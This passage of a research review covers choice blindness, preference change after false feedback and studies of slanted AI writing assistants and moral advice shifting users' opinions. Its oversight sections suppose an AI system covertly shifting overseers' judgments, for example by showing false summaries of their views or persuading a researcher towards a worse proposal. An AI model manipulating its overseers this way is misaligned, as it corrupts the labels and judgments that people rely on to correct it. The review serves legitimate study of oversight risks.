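|---|---|---|---|
| Incompetent researcher | 11% | 44% | 30% |
| Competent researcher | 15% | 11% | 15% |
| No error message | 13% | 13% | 29% |

At the first swap after the error, 12 of the 27 people who had met the incompetent researcher objected, compared with 3 of the 26 who had met the competent one. By the last swap, the differences between the groups were small enough to be due to chance.

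The other two experiments gave some participants a reason to doubt the researchers. In one, with 41 students, the actor posed as another participant in the waiting room and either praised the laboratory or criticized it. At the first swap, 25% of the students who had heard criticism objected, and none of those who had heard praise did. By the third swap, the figures were 15% and 14%. In the other experiment, 442 people took part online, and a welcome message made the research team sound either experienced or inexperienced. People who read the message suggesting inexperience objected more often at the first swap but not at the later ones. This evidence was weaker, because the difference only just reached statistical significance in a one-sided test.

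The groups in each experiment saw the same faces for the same length of time, so the number of objections can't measure only how well people detect a mismatch. People who trusted the researcher may have noticed the swaps and kept quiet, but doubt could also have made the others look more carefully.

### A threshold for objecting

Marchant and colleagues suggest explaining their results with signal detection theory, a model of how people decide whether a faint signal is real. Suppose that each time a participant sees the returned photograph, she gets some feeling of mismatch. Its strength varies from trial to trial along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The average is 0 when the photograph is the right one and 1.5 when it is the wrong one. The distance between these averages, 1.5, is her sensitivity. She objects whenever the feeling is stronger than some threshold t:

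Share of swaps reported = 1 − Φ(t − 1.5)

Share of false alarms = 1 − Φ(t)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, and a false alarm is an objection to a photograph she actually chose.

| Threshold | Swaps reported | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 2% |
| 1 | 69% | 16% |

Her sensitivity is the same in both rows, but she reports more than twice as many swaps with the lower threshold. An experimenter who counted only her reports would wrongly conclude that she had become better at telling the photographs apart.

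In this model, trust in the experimenter raises the threshold. Vogel, Johansson and colleagues (2022) similarly suggest, in *Choice blindness persists despite explicit instructions to detect false feedbacks*, that choice blindness occurs when people's belief that the feedback is reliable overrides signs of a mismatch. In the online experiment with 200 people, the later the first swap came, the less likely those doing the ordinary task were to catch it. Each correct photograph before the swap may have given them another reason to trust the computer.

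We can use false alarms to check whether only the threshold moved. In the waiting-room experiment, students who had heard bad things about the laboratory reported 20% of the swaps, with 2.9% false alarms. The other students reported 8%, with 0.4% false alarms. Under the model, these figures correspond to sensitivities of about 1.1 and 1.2, so a lower threshold can explain the difference, although the 0.4% comes from about one false alarm.

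The model fits the fake-error experiment less well. Lowering the threshold enough to raise reports from the competent researcher's 11% to 44% should have produced about 13% false alarms, but the actual figure after the error was 2.2%. That figure is an average over several trials, during which the effect was fading, but the gap is still large. People who had met the incompetent researcher probably checked the photographs more carefully and also spoke up more readily.

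The model can include covert detection if people have two thresholds, a lower one for noticing that something is wrong and a higher one for mentioning it. With thresholds of 1 and 2, the participant in the example would notice 69% of the swaps and report 31%. She would notice 38% without mentioning them, which is a little over half of the swaps she doesn't report. The real boundary between noticing and not noticing may be less sharp, because noticing can come in degrees. In experiments where an unexpected object appears on a screen, people who say they saw nothing unusual can often guess its colour or position better than chance.

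### A wrong record with an unchanged mind

Suppose a company's software shows a labeller two answers from an AI system, records the one she rejected as her preference, and then asks her to explain her choice. If she notices the swap but assumes she misclicked, she still holds her original view and would give the right label if asked again. If she doesn't notice, she may start to believe that the recorded preference is her own. In both cases the record is wrong, and a reward model learns from it.

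The company could recover many of the errors she noticed but didn't mention by asking her at the end of a session which labels had looked wrong, much as the memory test did. It could also tell her that the software sometimes makes mistakes and give her an easy way to object. But to find the errors she never noticed, the company would need a separate copy of her original answers that the faulty software couldn't alter. People missed 24% of swaps even when they were looking for them, which suggests that such a copy would be worth keeping.

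The effect of a competent experimenter may extend to AI systems, although Marchant and colleagues tested only trust in human researchers. An overseer whose AI system is nearly always right has good reason to assume that any mismatch is her own mistake.

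## Does accepting a swapped answer change later opinions?

A person who accepts a swapped answer might go back to her original opinion the next time someone asks, or she might repeat the false answer because she now believes it is hers. To find out, researchers have asked people the same question again after a swap, sometimes minutes later and sometimes after a week or more.

### Choosing between the same faces again

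Johansson and colleagues repeated the card trick with 40 people, who chose one face from each of 15 pairs and explained six of their choices. The experimenter swapped the photographs in three of those six. After each explanation, people rated both faces in the pair. They then went through all the pairs again, with no swaps, and finally rated every face on its own.

People picked their original choice again 93% of the time when they had received the face they chose, but only 57% of the time when they had received the other one. The 57% includes the third of the swaps that people reported at some point. For the unreported swaps it was 44%, so people more often picked the face they had first rejected. In the final ratings, on a scale from 1 to 10, people rated their original choice 1.2 points higher than the other face in the unswapped pairs and 0.2 points higher in the swapped ones.

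People had also looked longer at the face in their hand, and familiarity alone can make a face more attractive. In a second experiment, 20 people did the card trick without any ratings, while 20 others just held one face from a pair for ten seconds, knowing whether it was the one they had chosen. Holding the rejected face lowered the share of people who repeated their choice from 88% to 78%, a drop that could easily be due to chance. The card trick lowered it from 83% to 62%. Familiarity may explain part of the shift, but probably not all of it.

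Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, pointed out another problem. In the 40-person experiment, people always rated the face in their hand before the other one, which could have influenced their later answers. To avoid this, Taya and colleagues put all the ratings in a separate task. Thirty-two people in Singapore chose between 20 pairs of faces on a computer, which swapped five of them, and about six minutes later they rated the faces one by one in random order. Twenty-five of them rated the faces again online, on average 16 days later. The table shows how far ahead those 25 people rated the face they had originally chosen, in standard deviations:

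| | Same day | About 16 days later |
|---|---|---|
| Explained their real choice | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| Chose without explaining | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Explained a swapped choice | 0.38 | 0.55 |

On the same day, the swap clearly weakened people's preference for their original choice, though on average they still preferred it. By the second rating, the effect had disappeared or become too small to detect in a sample of 25 people.

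### A flaw in older experiments

Psychologists studied whether choosing changes preferences long before they studied choice blindness. In 1956, Jack Brehm had people rate some items, choose between two that they had rated about equally, and then rate all the items again. The second time, they rated the chosen item higher and the rejected one lower. Many later experiments found the same pattern, and psychologists took it as evidence that choosing an item makes people like it more.

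*How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (Chen and Risen, 2010) showed that this pattern can appear even if nobody's preferences change. Suppose 100 people each rate two posters 5. Ratings are imprecise, and half of these people actually like the first poster at a level of 6 and the second at 4, while the other half feel the opposite. Everyone chooses the poster they actually prefer. When they rate the posters again, their new errors average out, so the chosen posters average about 6 and the rejected ones about 4. Choosing seems to have caused this two-point gap because it appears in the ratings only afterward, but people already had these preferences when they gave their first ratings.

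Chen and Risen tested this by having some people rate the items twice before choosing. The ratings still moved apart in the direction of the later choice, which can't have caused the movement. Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, later showed that the theorem behind the criticism is incorrect as stated, though it holds in a particular case. But the experiment doesn't depend on the theorem.

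One way to avoid the problem is to decide at random which option counts as chosen, so that it doesn't depend on what the person already liked. False feedback does this, because the experimenter decides at random whether to swap the photographs. Johansson and colleagues also compared people by which face they ended up holding. People who held the left face later rated it 0.9 points above the right one, and people who held the right face later rated it 0.1 points above the left one.

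Another way is to have people choose without seeing the options. Nakamura and Kawabata (2013), in *I Choose, Therefore I Like*, told 20 people that two faces would flash up too briefly to see and that they should pick the one they preferred by intuition. The flash actually showed two copies of an unrelated face. Two faces that the person had earlier rated equally then appeared, with a frame around the one they had supposedly picked. People later rated the framed faces higher than before, while their ratings of the others did not change.

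The effect depended on the question. When other participants had to pick the face they liked less, or the rounder one, their ratings of the faces they picked did not go up. So people apparently rate a face higher only if they believe they picked it because they liked it.

Effects in such experiments tend to be small. Johansson and colleagues cite *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm* (Izuma and Murayama, 2013), which reports an average of d = 0.26 across four studies that avoided the flaw. The card trick's effect on the final ratings was much larger, at d = 0.73. Some of the small effects may last, though. Nakamura and Kawabata describe a study of holiday destinations in which people's preferences were still different two and a half to three years after they chose.

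### Political opinions a week later

*False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) looked for a lasting effect on opinions that people care about more. The first experiment had 140 participants, recruited on a Swedish campus, and the second repeated it with 232.

1. The participant rated 12 political statements on a tablet by marking a line from 0 (completely disagree) to 100 (completely agree), and also rated how confident they were in each answer. One statement proposed that the state should take over responsibility for schools from local municipalities.
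2. The experimenter went over four of the answers with the participant. The software had moved two of them across the midpoint, to a random position between 15 and 35 or between 65 and 85.
3. The participant read out each statement and said what the answer on the screen meant. Half of the participants also had to explain why they held that view. They could all press a button to change an answer.
4. A few minutes later, the participant rated the four statements again on paper, mixed in with others.
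5. About a week later, the participant rated them once more, and only then learned about the swaps.

Participants accepted 52% of the swapped answers in the first experiment and 50% in the second. This table shows how many answers were later on the opposite side of the midpoint from the original one:

| | First experiment, same day | First experiment, after a week | Second experiment, same day | Second experiment, after a week |
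|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted swaps | 73% | 41% | 67% | 47% |
| Corrected swaps | 10% | 10% | 6% | 8% |
| Untouched answers | 11% | 12% | 13% | 17% |

### How much of the change did the swaps cause?

The swaps may not account for the whole 29-point difference between accepted swaps (41%) and untouched answers (12%). The researchers picked the answers to swap at random, but which swaps were accepted depended on the participants, who more often accepted swaps of opinions they held weakly. In the first experiment, their average confidence in the original answer was 56 out of 100 for the swaps they accepted and 70 for the ones they corrected. Weak opinions change more easily even without a swap, since someone who first marked 53 has to move only four points to end up on the other side.

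A fair comparison is between all the swapped answers, accepted or corrected, and all the untouched ones. The figures for swapped answers combine the first two rows of the table, weighted by the number of answers in each. In the first experiment, 26% of the swapped answers were on the other side after a week, compared with 12% of the untouched ones. In the second, the figures were 27% and 17%. The swaps therefore moved about one answer in seven to the other side in the first experiment and one in ten in the second.

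The published analysis makes the same comparison for the average distance that answers moved. It estimates how far the swaps shifted answers on the same day, and how much of that shift had gone a week later:

First experiment: 12.8 points the same day, 12.8 − 8.2 = 4.6 after a week

Second experiment: 12.1 points the same day, 12.1 − 4.8 = 7.3 after a week

These averages include the swaps that people corrected. If a corrected swap has no effect, the whole shift comes from the half that people accepted. An accepted swap would then shift the answer by an average of about 9 points after a week in the first experiment (4.6 / 0.52) and 15 in the second (7.3 / 0.50).

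Strandberg and colleagues compare the shift in accepted answers with a door-to-door campaign in which conversations of about ten minutes moved attitudes towards transgender people by around 10 points out of 100. The shift of 5 to 7 points across all swaps is a better comparison, because the campaign's average also includes the people it failed to persuade. That is still a large shift for a brief exchange in which the experimenter gave no arguments. Part of it may come from the same-day retest, because a week later some people may have been remembering the answer they gave in that retest, which really was their own.

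### The role of giving reasons

When participants accepted a swapped answer, their opinions shifted about 10 points more on the same day if they had explained the answer. A week later, in the two experiments combined, their opinions were still about 20 points from their original answers if they had explained the swapped answer, and about 10 points if they had only read it out. Strandberg and colleagues conclude that people partly persuade themselves by arguing for the false answer.

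This comparison also leaves out the corrected swaps, and people who had to give reasons corrected more of them (53% against 44% in the first experiment, and 56% against 46% in the second). The swaps they accepted may therefore have involved particularly weak opinions, which would have shifted further anyway. Across all swapped answers, corrected or not, giving reasons added only 3.0 points to the same-day shift in the first experiment and 3.4 in the second, and neither increase was statistically significant.

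In the second experiment, explanations took about a minute and a half on average. Among people who accepted a swapped answer, those who explained it for longer did not shift more, though they perhaps should have if people persuade themselves by arguing. When people corrected a swap, those who took longer to do so moved slightly further towards the false answer. The researchers had the impression that many of them had begun to defend it before correcting it.

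So having to give reasons may help people catch a swap, but it may also strengthen the effect of a swap they miss. If a company asked labellers to justify the preferences it had on record for them, they would probably catch more of the errors, but any they missed might influence their later opinions more.

### From single answers to overall opinions

In these experiments, people answered the same question again or rated the same faces. A swap would matter more if it also changed their answers to broader questions, but the evidence is mixed. Altered answers changed voting intentions in the Swedish election study by Hall and colleagues, but not in the Argentine study, *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*.

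The Americans who defended falsely moderate ratings of Clinton and Trump didn't become more moderate about the candidates' competence either. *Depolarizing American voters* (Strandberg, Olson and colleagues, 2020) reports an average gap between the two candidates of 53 points in the group with altered ratings and 48 in the control group. The group with altered ratings was therefore less moderate, though the difference could easily be chance. The false American totals may have had less effect than the Swedish ones because they only suggested an open mind, whereas the Swedish ones favoured the other side. The researchers then explained the trick to participants, which McGill University says was done to prevent any longer-term effect, so the study can't show what would have happened a week later.

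### Why opinions shift

Johansson and colleagues favour self-perception theory, which holds that people work out what they think partly by observing their own behaviour, much as they would someone else's. A woman who sees that she apparently marked 25 for a proposal concludes that she must be against it. Scientific American's *How Political Opinions Change*, co-written by a member of the research team, describes someone who has laid out red trousers for the evening. If her partner says she should have picked the blue pair, she will defend the red. But if her partner secretly swaps in the blue pair, she may assume she made a mistake or forgot changing her mind, and then decide the blue trousers look rather good.

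According to cognitive dissonance theory, people feel uneasy about having chosen something with obvious drawbacks, and they reduce the unease by deciding that they like it. Both theories can explain why picking the rounder face had no effect, since that choice doesn't indicate whether someone likes the face, but not why picking the less attractive face also had none.

Johansson and colleagues rejected dissonance as an explanation mainly because people's pupils did not widen when they missed a swap, which suggested that nothing was bothering them. That argument is now much weaker because Grassi and colleagues found that pupils widened even when people didn't report a swap, though this doesn't establish that they felt uncomfortable.

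A simpler possibility is that people remember the false answer and repeat it. In *Self-delivered misinformation*, people who had accepted altered answers later filled in a memory questionnaire, and 68% of those answers had shifted toward the alteration. Only 19% of unaltered answers changed at all. Like the earlier comparison, this one is weakened by including only the alterations that people accepted.

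Strandberg and colleagues suggest that people may combine their memories of the real answer and the false one. If w is the weight of the false answer, then:

new answer = (1 − w) × original answer + w × false answer

If we flip the scale where necessary so that every original answer is above 50, the original answers in the first experiment averaged about 73 and the false ones about 25, which is 48 points apart. When people accepted a false answer, their later answers had moved toward it by about 24 points on the same day and 13 after a week, so w was roughly 0.5 at first and 0.27 later. We can't tell from these averages whether individuals blended the two answers. Half of them might have adopted the false answer completely while the others kept their own.

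If memory is the main cause, the effect should fade as people forget the false answer, unless something reminds them of it. Strandberg and colleagues expect that further arguments for the false answer would move people closer to it, but they did not test this. An AI system that regularly showed an overseer a false summary of her views could provide both the reminders and the arguments.

People may also change their minds knowingly, which Grassi and colleagues list among the reasons someone might accept a swap without objecting. A participant could see the altered answer, remember that she had marked something else, and decide that the new answer was better. In the Argentine study, participants changed about 7% of their answers even when nobody had altered them. If knowing changes of mind explained most of the shift, the swap would have worked more like a prompt to reconsider than a deception.

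One way to test this is to tell people about the swap and then ask their opinion again. Nakamura and Kawabata did something similar in their last experiment, with 22 people. After the blind choices but before the final ratings, they told participants that the choices had been random and could not have reflected anyone's preferences. Ratings of the "chosen" faces still went up, but the difference between them and the other faces was no longer statistically significant. Strandberg and colleagues revealed the swaps only after the last political questionnaire, so their results can't show how many people would have kept their new opinions after learning about the swaps.

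## Which judgments are hard to shift, and what helps people hold to them?

In the political experiments by Strandberg and colleagues, participants corrected about half of the swapped answers, so researchers can compare the opinions people kept with the ones they gave up and look for what made the difference.

### Strong and confident opinions

Strandberg and colleagues measured the strength of an opinion by how far the participant's mark was from the midpoint of the scale. Participants also rated their confidence in each answer. The table shows how often a typical participant would correct a swap, according to the article's statistical models. "Strong" and "weak" opinions, and "high" and "low" confidence, are one standard deviation above or below the average.

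| Original opinion | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Strong, high confidence | 79% | 80% |
| Weak, high confidence | 44% | 53% |
| Strong, low confidence | 11% | 54% |
| Weak, low confidence | 26% | 19% |

The top and bottom rows are the most reliable, because strength and confidence usually went together and few answers fell into the middle two.

Strandberg, Hall and colleagues (2019), in *Correction of Manipulated Responses in the Choice Blindness Paradigm*, looked for other predictors. They swapped three political answers for each of 118 people, who corrected 58% of the swaps. Strength again made a large difference. Their model implies that a typical participant would correct about 90% of swaps if her original mark was 43 points from the midpoint, and about 21% if it was 15 points away. A swap has to move an extreme mark further to get it across the midpoint, which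 may make the swap easier to spot. But the mark's final distance past the midpoint had only a small and uncertain effect, so the size of the move is probably not the whole explanation.

People's ratings of how important an issue was to them, and how committed they were to their view, didn't clearly improve the predictions. The result for commitment is inconclusive, since more committed people were estimated to make more corrections, but the range of plausible values only just included zero.

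Analytic skill seems to help. In the second of the 2018 experiments, participants tried three puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. According to the statistical model, someone who solved none of the puzzles would correct about 38% of the swaps, and someone who solved all three about 68%. People who did well may have remembered their answers better or read the screen more carefully. Enjoying hard thinking, which the 2019 experiment measured with a questionnaire, had no detectable effect.

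Political involvement may not help much either. It did not predict corrections in the second 2018 experiment, and neither involvement nor political interest had a clear effect in the 2019 experiment. In the earlier survey of moral views, however, politically involved people made more corrections.

These traits helped people catch swaps, but they didn't seem to reduce the effect of the swaps they missed. Strandberg and colleagues found no sign that a high puzzle score reduced the later change in opinion.

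### Familiar options and important ones

In *Can chocolate cure blindness?*, Somerville and McGowan (2016) tested children aged 8 to 12 with women's faces and with chocolates. The children often missed swapped faces, as adults do, but only 10–20% of them missed a swapped chocolate. Children who liked chocolate more were better at noticing the swap, but noticing did not depend on how strongly a child preferred one chocolate to the others or on whether the child would get to keep it. The children may have noticed mainly because they knew the chocolates well and could tell them apart, which they could do even when they only slightly preferred the one they picked.

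How much detail people take in may matter for faces too. In *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2018), 60 students detected 34% of swaps between neutral faces but only 18% of swaps between sad ones. Students who mentioned fewer features when describing sad faces also tended to detect fewer swaps between them.

There is much less evidence that people catch more swaps when a choice matters to them personally. In *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, Sauerland, Sagana and colleagues (2014) asked 87 German pupils aged 11 to 16 to choose between pictures of classroom chairs, vending machines and other school items. About half believed that their headmaster would use their answers to decide what to buy. When the computer swapped the chairs, 11.1% of these pupils objected in their written comments, compared with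 9.5% of the others. In a later questionnaire, 57.8% of the pupils who believed their answers would be used identified the swap, compared with 54.8% of the others.

The experiment had fewer than 50 pupils in each group, so it could have missed a moderate difference. A second experiment, with 117 younger children, compared personal questions ("Which animal do you like better?") with factual ones ("Which animal is faster?"). The children caught 57% of the toy swaps after personal questions and 51% after factual ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Other measures gave inconsistent results.

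Real rewards haven't helped people notice swaps either. Shoppers who knew they would take home their chosen jam or tea caught no more swaps than other shoppers, and the same was true of children who got to keep their chocolate. But none of these experiments involved a serious decision, such as whether to have surgery, so they can't show that high stakes make no difference.

Choice blindness also extends beyond tastes and opinions. Sauerland and colleagues cite an experiment in which people accepted altered reports of rules they had broken. *This is the person you selected* (2014) describes a field experiment in which pedestrians picked someone they had met out of a line-up, and the researchers then switched the person picked. At first, 68% didn't report the switch, and 40% still didn't report it in a final questionnaire. Witnesses who had picked the right person were more likely to detect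 the switch afterwards, which again suggests that a good memory of the original helps.

### Stability outside the laboratory

Political loyalties can be stable. Strandberg and colleagues cite research by the psychologists David Sears and Carolyn Funk, who found that people's party loyalty stayed the same over almost four decades. Only a minority of individual attitudes fluctuated, and only gradually.

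Campaigns also find it hard to change how people vote. In 2018, the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments that tested campaign contact, such as canvassing and leaflets, in American general elections. Their best estimate of the average effect on which candidate people chose was zero. Some early contact did persuade people, but the effect faded before election day.

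A sticker that changes a voter's answers on a survey form can shift her opinions when a campaign can't. She knows that a canvasser at her door wants something, and she usually knows which party she supports. In a choice blindness experiment, the false answer appears to be her own, so she has no outside source to distrust. The experiments also measured her opinions within minutes or days, whereas campaigns have to change what she does on election day.

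Long-term stability doesn't show that an opinion would survive a deliberate attempt to change it. Someone who votes the same way for forty years may also have had much the same friends, neighbours and newspapers for most of that time. In the experiments by Strandberg and colleagues, answers stayed about the same on average over a week unless participants had accepted a swapped answer as their own.

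Moral judgments can vary even when nobody is trying to influence them. In 2024, Kyle Boerstler and colleagues asked people which of two patients should receive a kidney, and repeated the questions in ten sessions over two weeks. On controversial cases, people changed their answers about 10–18% of the time. They were less consistent on cases that they found difficult and that took them longer to decide. Asking someone only once therefore doesn't show whether their judgment is stable.

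### Does expertise protect people?

Expertise doesn't reliably protect people from the effects of wording. In 1982, the physician Barbara McNeil and several colleagues, including Tversky, gave 424 physicians figures on two treatments for lung cancer. Surgery carried a higher immediate risk than radiation but gave better long-term survival. When the figures showed how many patients survived, 84% of the physicians preferred surgery, compared with 50% when the figures showed how many died.

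Any physician can work out that a 90% survival rate means that 10% die. But medical knowledge doesn't settle how much immediate risk a patient should accept for a better chance of a long life, so the wording could still influence physicians' judgment about that tradeoff.

The results for judges are more mixed. Chris Guthrie, Jeffrey Rachlinski and Andrew Wistrich tested 167 American federal magistrate judges in 2001 and found that describing options as gains or losses influenced them less than it usually influences other people. Anchors still affected them. Judges who first had to rule on a baseless argument that a case was worth less than $75,000 awarded about 30% less in damages than judges who hadn't seen the argument.

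Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman (2015) found that the wording and order of moral cases influenced professional philosophers as much as they influenced other academics. The cases were a version of the disease problem and some well-known dilemmas about runaway trolleys. The effects were no smaller among philosophers who said they were experts on these issues, or who said they had already held a stable opinion on them.

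There is less evidence about choice blindness in experts, because most participants have been students or members of the public. *Choice Blindness in a Military Setting* (2026) is one of the few studies of it in a professional field. In the pension experiment, McLaughlin and Somerville found that financial sophistication significantly predicted whether people caught a swapped fund. Expertise probably helps most when it gives people something definite to check, such as whether a fund holds American bonds or Asian shares.

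### What helps people hold to a judgment

Guided recall has improved detection the most. In 2013, Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the face experiment, but for some choices an interviewer helped participants recall in detail how they had chosen. With the interview, detection rose from 33% to 80%. The researchers took this as evidence that people can learn to observe their own decisions. A simpler explanation is that going over a choice in detail strengthens the memory of it, which would protect people just as well. But such interviews take time and require a trained interviewer, so they would be hard to use for thousands of preference labels.

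Warnings are easier to give but less effective. In 2018, Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach warned people making eyewitness identifications that errors might occur. Those people noticed swaps sooner but didn't notice more of them overall. Instructions worked better in Vogel's online experiment, where people knew that swaps would happen and that their job was to find them. A standing notice that a system "can make mistakes" is closer to the 2018 warning than to Vogel's instructions. Marchant and colleagues found that doubts about the experimenter also made people object more, but the effect soon faded.

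Writing down reasons may help only if people do it before they see the item again. The German pupils wrote their reasons while looking at the item on the screen, and about nine in ten wrote nothing to suggest that it was the wrong one. If they had written their reasons beforehand, they would have had a record to compare the item with.

But people who write their reasons before choosing may choose differently. In 1993, the psychologist Timothy Wilson and colleagues let students pick a poster to take home. Students who had first analysed why they liked or disliked the posters tended to pick different ones from students who hadn't, and they were less satisfied with their choice a few weeks later. The safest time to write down reasons is probably just after the choice, before anyone shows the person a result.

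Extra time has helped in some experiments but not others. People who could look at the faces for as long as they liked caught more swaps, and defaults had less influence on people who weren't in a hurry. But when Schwitzgebel and Cushman made some participants wait before answering and encouraged them to think of other ways to describe the case, the effects of wording and order did not shrink. More time may help people who have something to remember or check, but do little for those forming an opinion as they go.

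Asking for the same judgment in several ways can reveal when an answer depends on how the question is asked, as it did with the casino gamblers. An overseer can use this to find judgments that need to be re-examined, though it doesn't show which answer to keep.

Even people who notice a swap may not return to exactly their original answer. When Strandberg and colleagues let participants correct swapped answers in the 2019 experiment, the new answers were on average 4.5 points weaker than the originals on the 100-point scale. Some of this could be ordinary variation, since people who repeat an extreme answer often move a little towards the middle. In 37% of the corrections, participants said they had misread or misunderstood something, and in 34% they blamed the equipment. In the other 29%, they said they had changed their minds, although the researchers had altered the answers.

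### How far experts agree about AI safety research

An overseer who judges AI research often has no test to run and no correct answer to look up. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how much experienced people agree on such judgments. Ten AI safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored 135 research proposals that an AI model had written. Four researchers scored each proposal alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

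Baig and colleagues assumed that a researcher preferred whichever proposal she scored higher, and checked how often the two researchers from the other pair had the same preference. Random choices would match 50% of the time.

| Preferences included | Agreement |
|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% |
| All, after discussion | 49% |
| Strong confidence, before discussion | 59% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion | 68% |
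| Strong confidence, after discussion, scores at least 2 points apart (out of 5) | 83% |

Discussion alone did not bring researchers into closer agreement with colleagues outside their pair. Agreement rose clearly only for the preferences that researchers still felt strongly about after a discussion, which were a small minority. One version of the 68% figure is based on 58 comparisons, 30 of them from a single researcher, and the 83% figure is based on fewer than 20.

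For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept only the clearest cases, which were 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher had judged with strong confidence and scored at least two points apart. Even for these, they estimate that other experienced researchers would agree with only 77% of the preferences.

More time might have helped the researchers agree. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* worked out that they had about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion. In 17% of the disagreements, one of the researchers had misread the proposal. But careful reading won't remove the 23% that came from different expectations about how well a technique would work, or the 21% that came from giving different weight to qualities such as importance and novelty.

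Two people can disagree and both hold firmly to their judgments, so low agreement doesn't show that these judgments are easy to shift. In one discussion, a researcher liked a proposal as a sensible first step while her partner thought it lacked novelty, and both kept roughly their initial rankings. But low agreement does make shifts harder to notice. If an AI system persuaded one researcher to prefer the worse of two proposals, her colleagues would see only one more disagreement among many.

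### Where overseers' tasks fall

Many judgments overseers make have the features that predict missed swaps. A labeller who compares two similar answers on an unfamiliar subject probably has a weak preference and little confidence in it. She also has no particular reason to remember which answer she picked an hour ago. Even an expert is in a similar position when choosing between two research proposals.

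Some technical tasks are safer because the overseer doesn't have to rely on her opinion. For example, she can check whether a program passes a test and repeat the check later, provided the AI system can't alter the test or the result.

Firm moral prohibitions are among the hardest judgments to shift. An overseer who is certain that an AI system must not help someone build a weapon would probably object if her records showed her approving of it. But she might not always object, since people in the Swedish park accepted some reversals even of their strongest moral opinions.

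Someone who is sure of a rule may be much less sure whether a particular output breaks it. She can be certain that an AI system should never deceive its users and still hesitate over whether a summary that leaves out an awkward fact is deceptive. An AI system could influence many of these decisions without weakening her belief in the rule.

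## How much do AI systems shift what people think?

The choice blindness experimenters needed a card trick or a hidden sticker to influence people. An AI system can influence people without such tricks, because they already ask it to suggest wording, give advice, discuss politics and comment on their behaviour. Researchers have tested how each of these affects people's opinions.

### Writing assistants with a slant

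In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The rest had an assistant based on GPT-3, an early language model, which suggested how to continue whenever they paused. Hidden instructions made the assistant argue to some of these participants that social media is good for society, and to others that it is bad. Participants could press a key to accept the suggested words, or ignore them and keep typing.

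People who wrote with an assistant were about twice as likely to argue for its side as people who wrote alone (d = 0.5). Their opinions also shifted, but less than half as much. In a survey after the task, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone (d = 0.22). The critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction (d = 0.19).

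Some participants probably accepted suggestions just to finish sooner, since the effect on the writing was largest among those who took less than 160 seconds. But the effect was about half as large among people who spent four to six minutes. Participants wrote 63% of their sentences without any help, and only 11.5% of their sentences were suggestions they accepted whole.

Few people noticed the slant. Of those who agreed with the assistant, 10% said its suggestions weren't reasonable and balanced, compared with 30% of those who disagreed with it. Only about one in five of those who disagreed thought the assistant had influenced their argument.

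People may also have misremembered what they used to think. After the task, Jakesch and colleagues asked participants whether they had previously believed that social media was good for society. The researchers had assigned people to groups at random, so the groups should have given about the same answers. Instead, the recalled opinions leaned towards the assistant's side by 0.14 standard deviations, about two-thirds of the shift in current opinions. Some participants may have wanted their two answers to match. But people who think they have always held their new opinion have no reason to suspect that something changed it.

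*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) reports two follow-up experiments. In one, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. Some wrote alone, some used an assistant that favoured testing, and some read a list of the assistant's arguments before writing without it. On a scale from 1 to 5, people who used the assistant ended up almost half a point closer to its position than people who wrote alone. Reading the list had a weaker effect, so the arguments themselves can't explain the whole shift.

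*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) reports that opinions also shifted among the roughly 30% of users who accepted none of the suggested words. These users had still read the suggestions, and perhaps had to think about each one to reject it.

The other experiment measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Those who wrote with a slanted assistant moved towards its position, while those who wrote alone didn't move. Neither warning participants about the bias before they wrote nor telling them about it straight afterwards measurably reduced the shift, though with participants spread over four topics and several conditions, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit.

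People who knew that a computer would swap faces caught many more of the swaps in Vogel's online experiment. A warning about a slanted assistant gives people less to look for, because a one-sided suggestion may be true and well written, and its slant is clear only from the arguments it leaves out. About three-quarters of the people who received suggestions called them reasonable and balanced, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

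*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers an account of how this happens. The suggestions draw the writer's attention while she is still working out what to say, and she adapts them to her own tone and experience. By the end, the AI's view of the issue is part of her reasoning. This plausibly describes how people construct an opinion, although the study wasn't designed to establish causes. Neither experiment by Williams-Ceci and colleagues tested whether the new opinions lasted.

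### Moral advice

*ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2023) reports an experiment using answers collected from ChatGPT two weeks after its release. When asked several times whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five, ChatGPT sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against. Each participant read one of these answers, followed by a dilemma about a runaway trolley that will kill five people. Some participants had to judge whether to divert it onto a track where it would kill one person, and others whether to push a large stranger off a bridge to stop it.

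The advice influenced judgments of both dilemmas. Most people normally oppose pushing the stranger, but here the majority view depended on which advice people had read. Yet 80% of participants said they would have made the same judgment without it. Krügel and colleagues tested this by comparing the judgments participants thought they would have made on their own. If participants could have set the advice aside, these judgments should have been about the same whichever advice they had read, but they differed, in most conditions by about as much as the actual judgments did. A smaller share of participants, 67%, thought other people would have judged the same way without advice.

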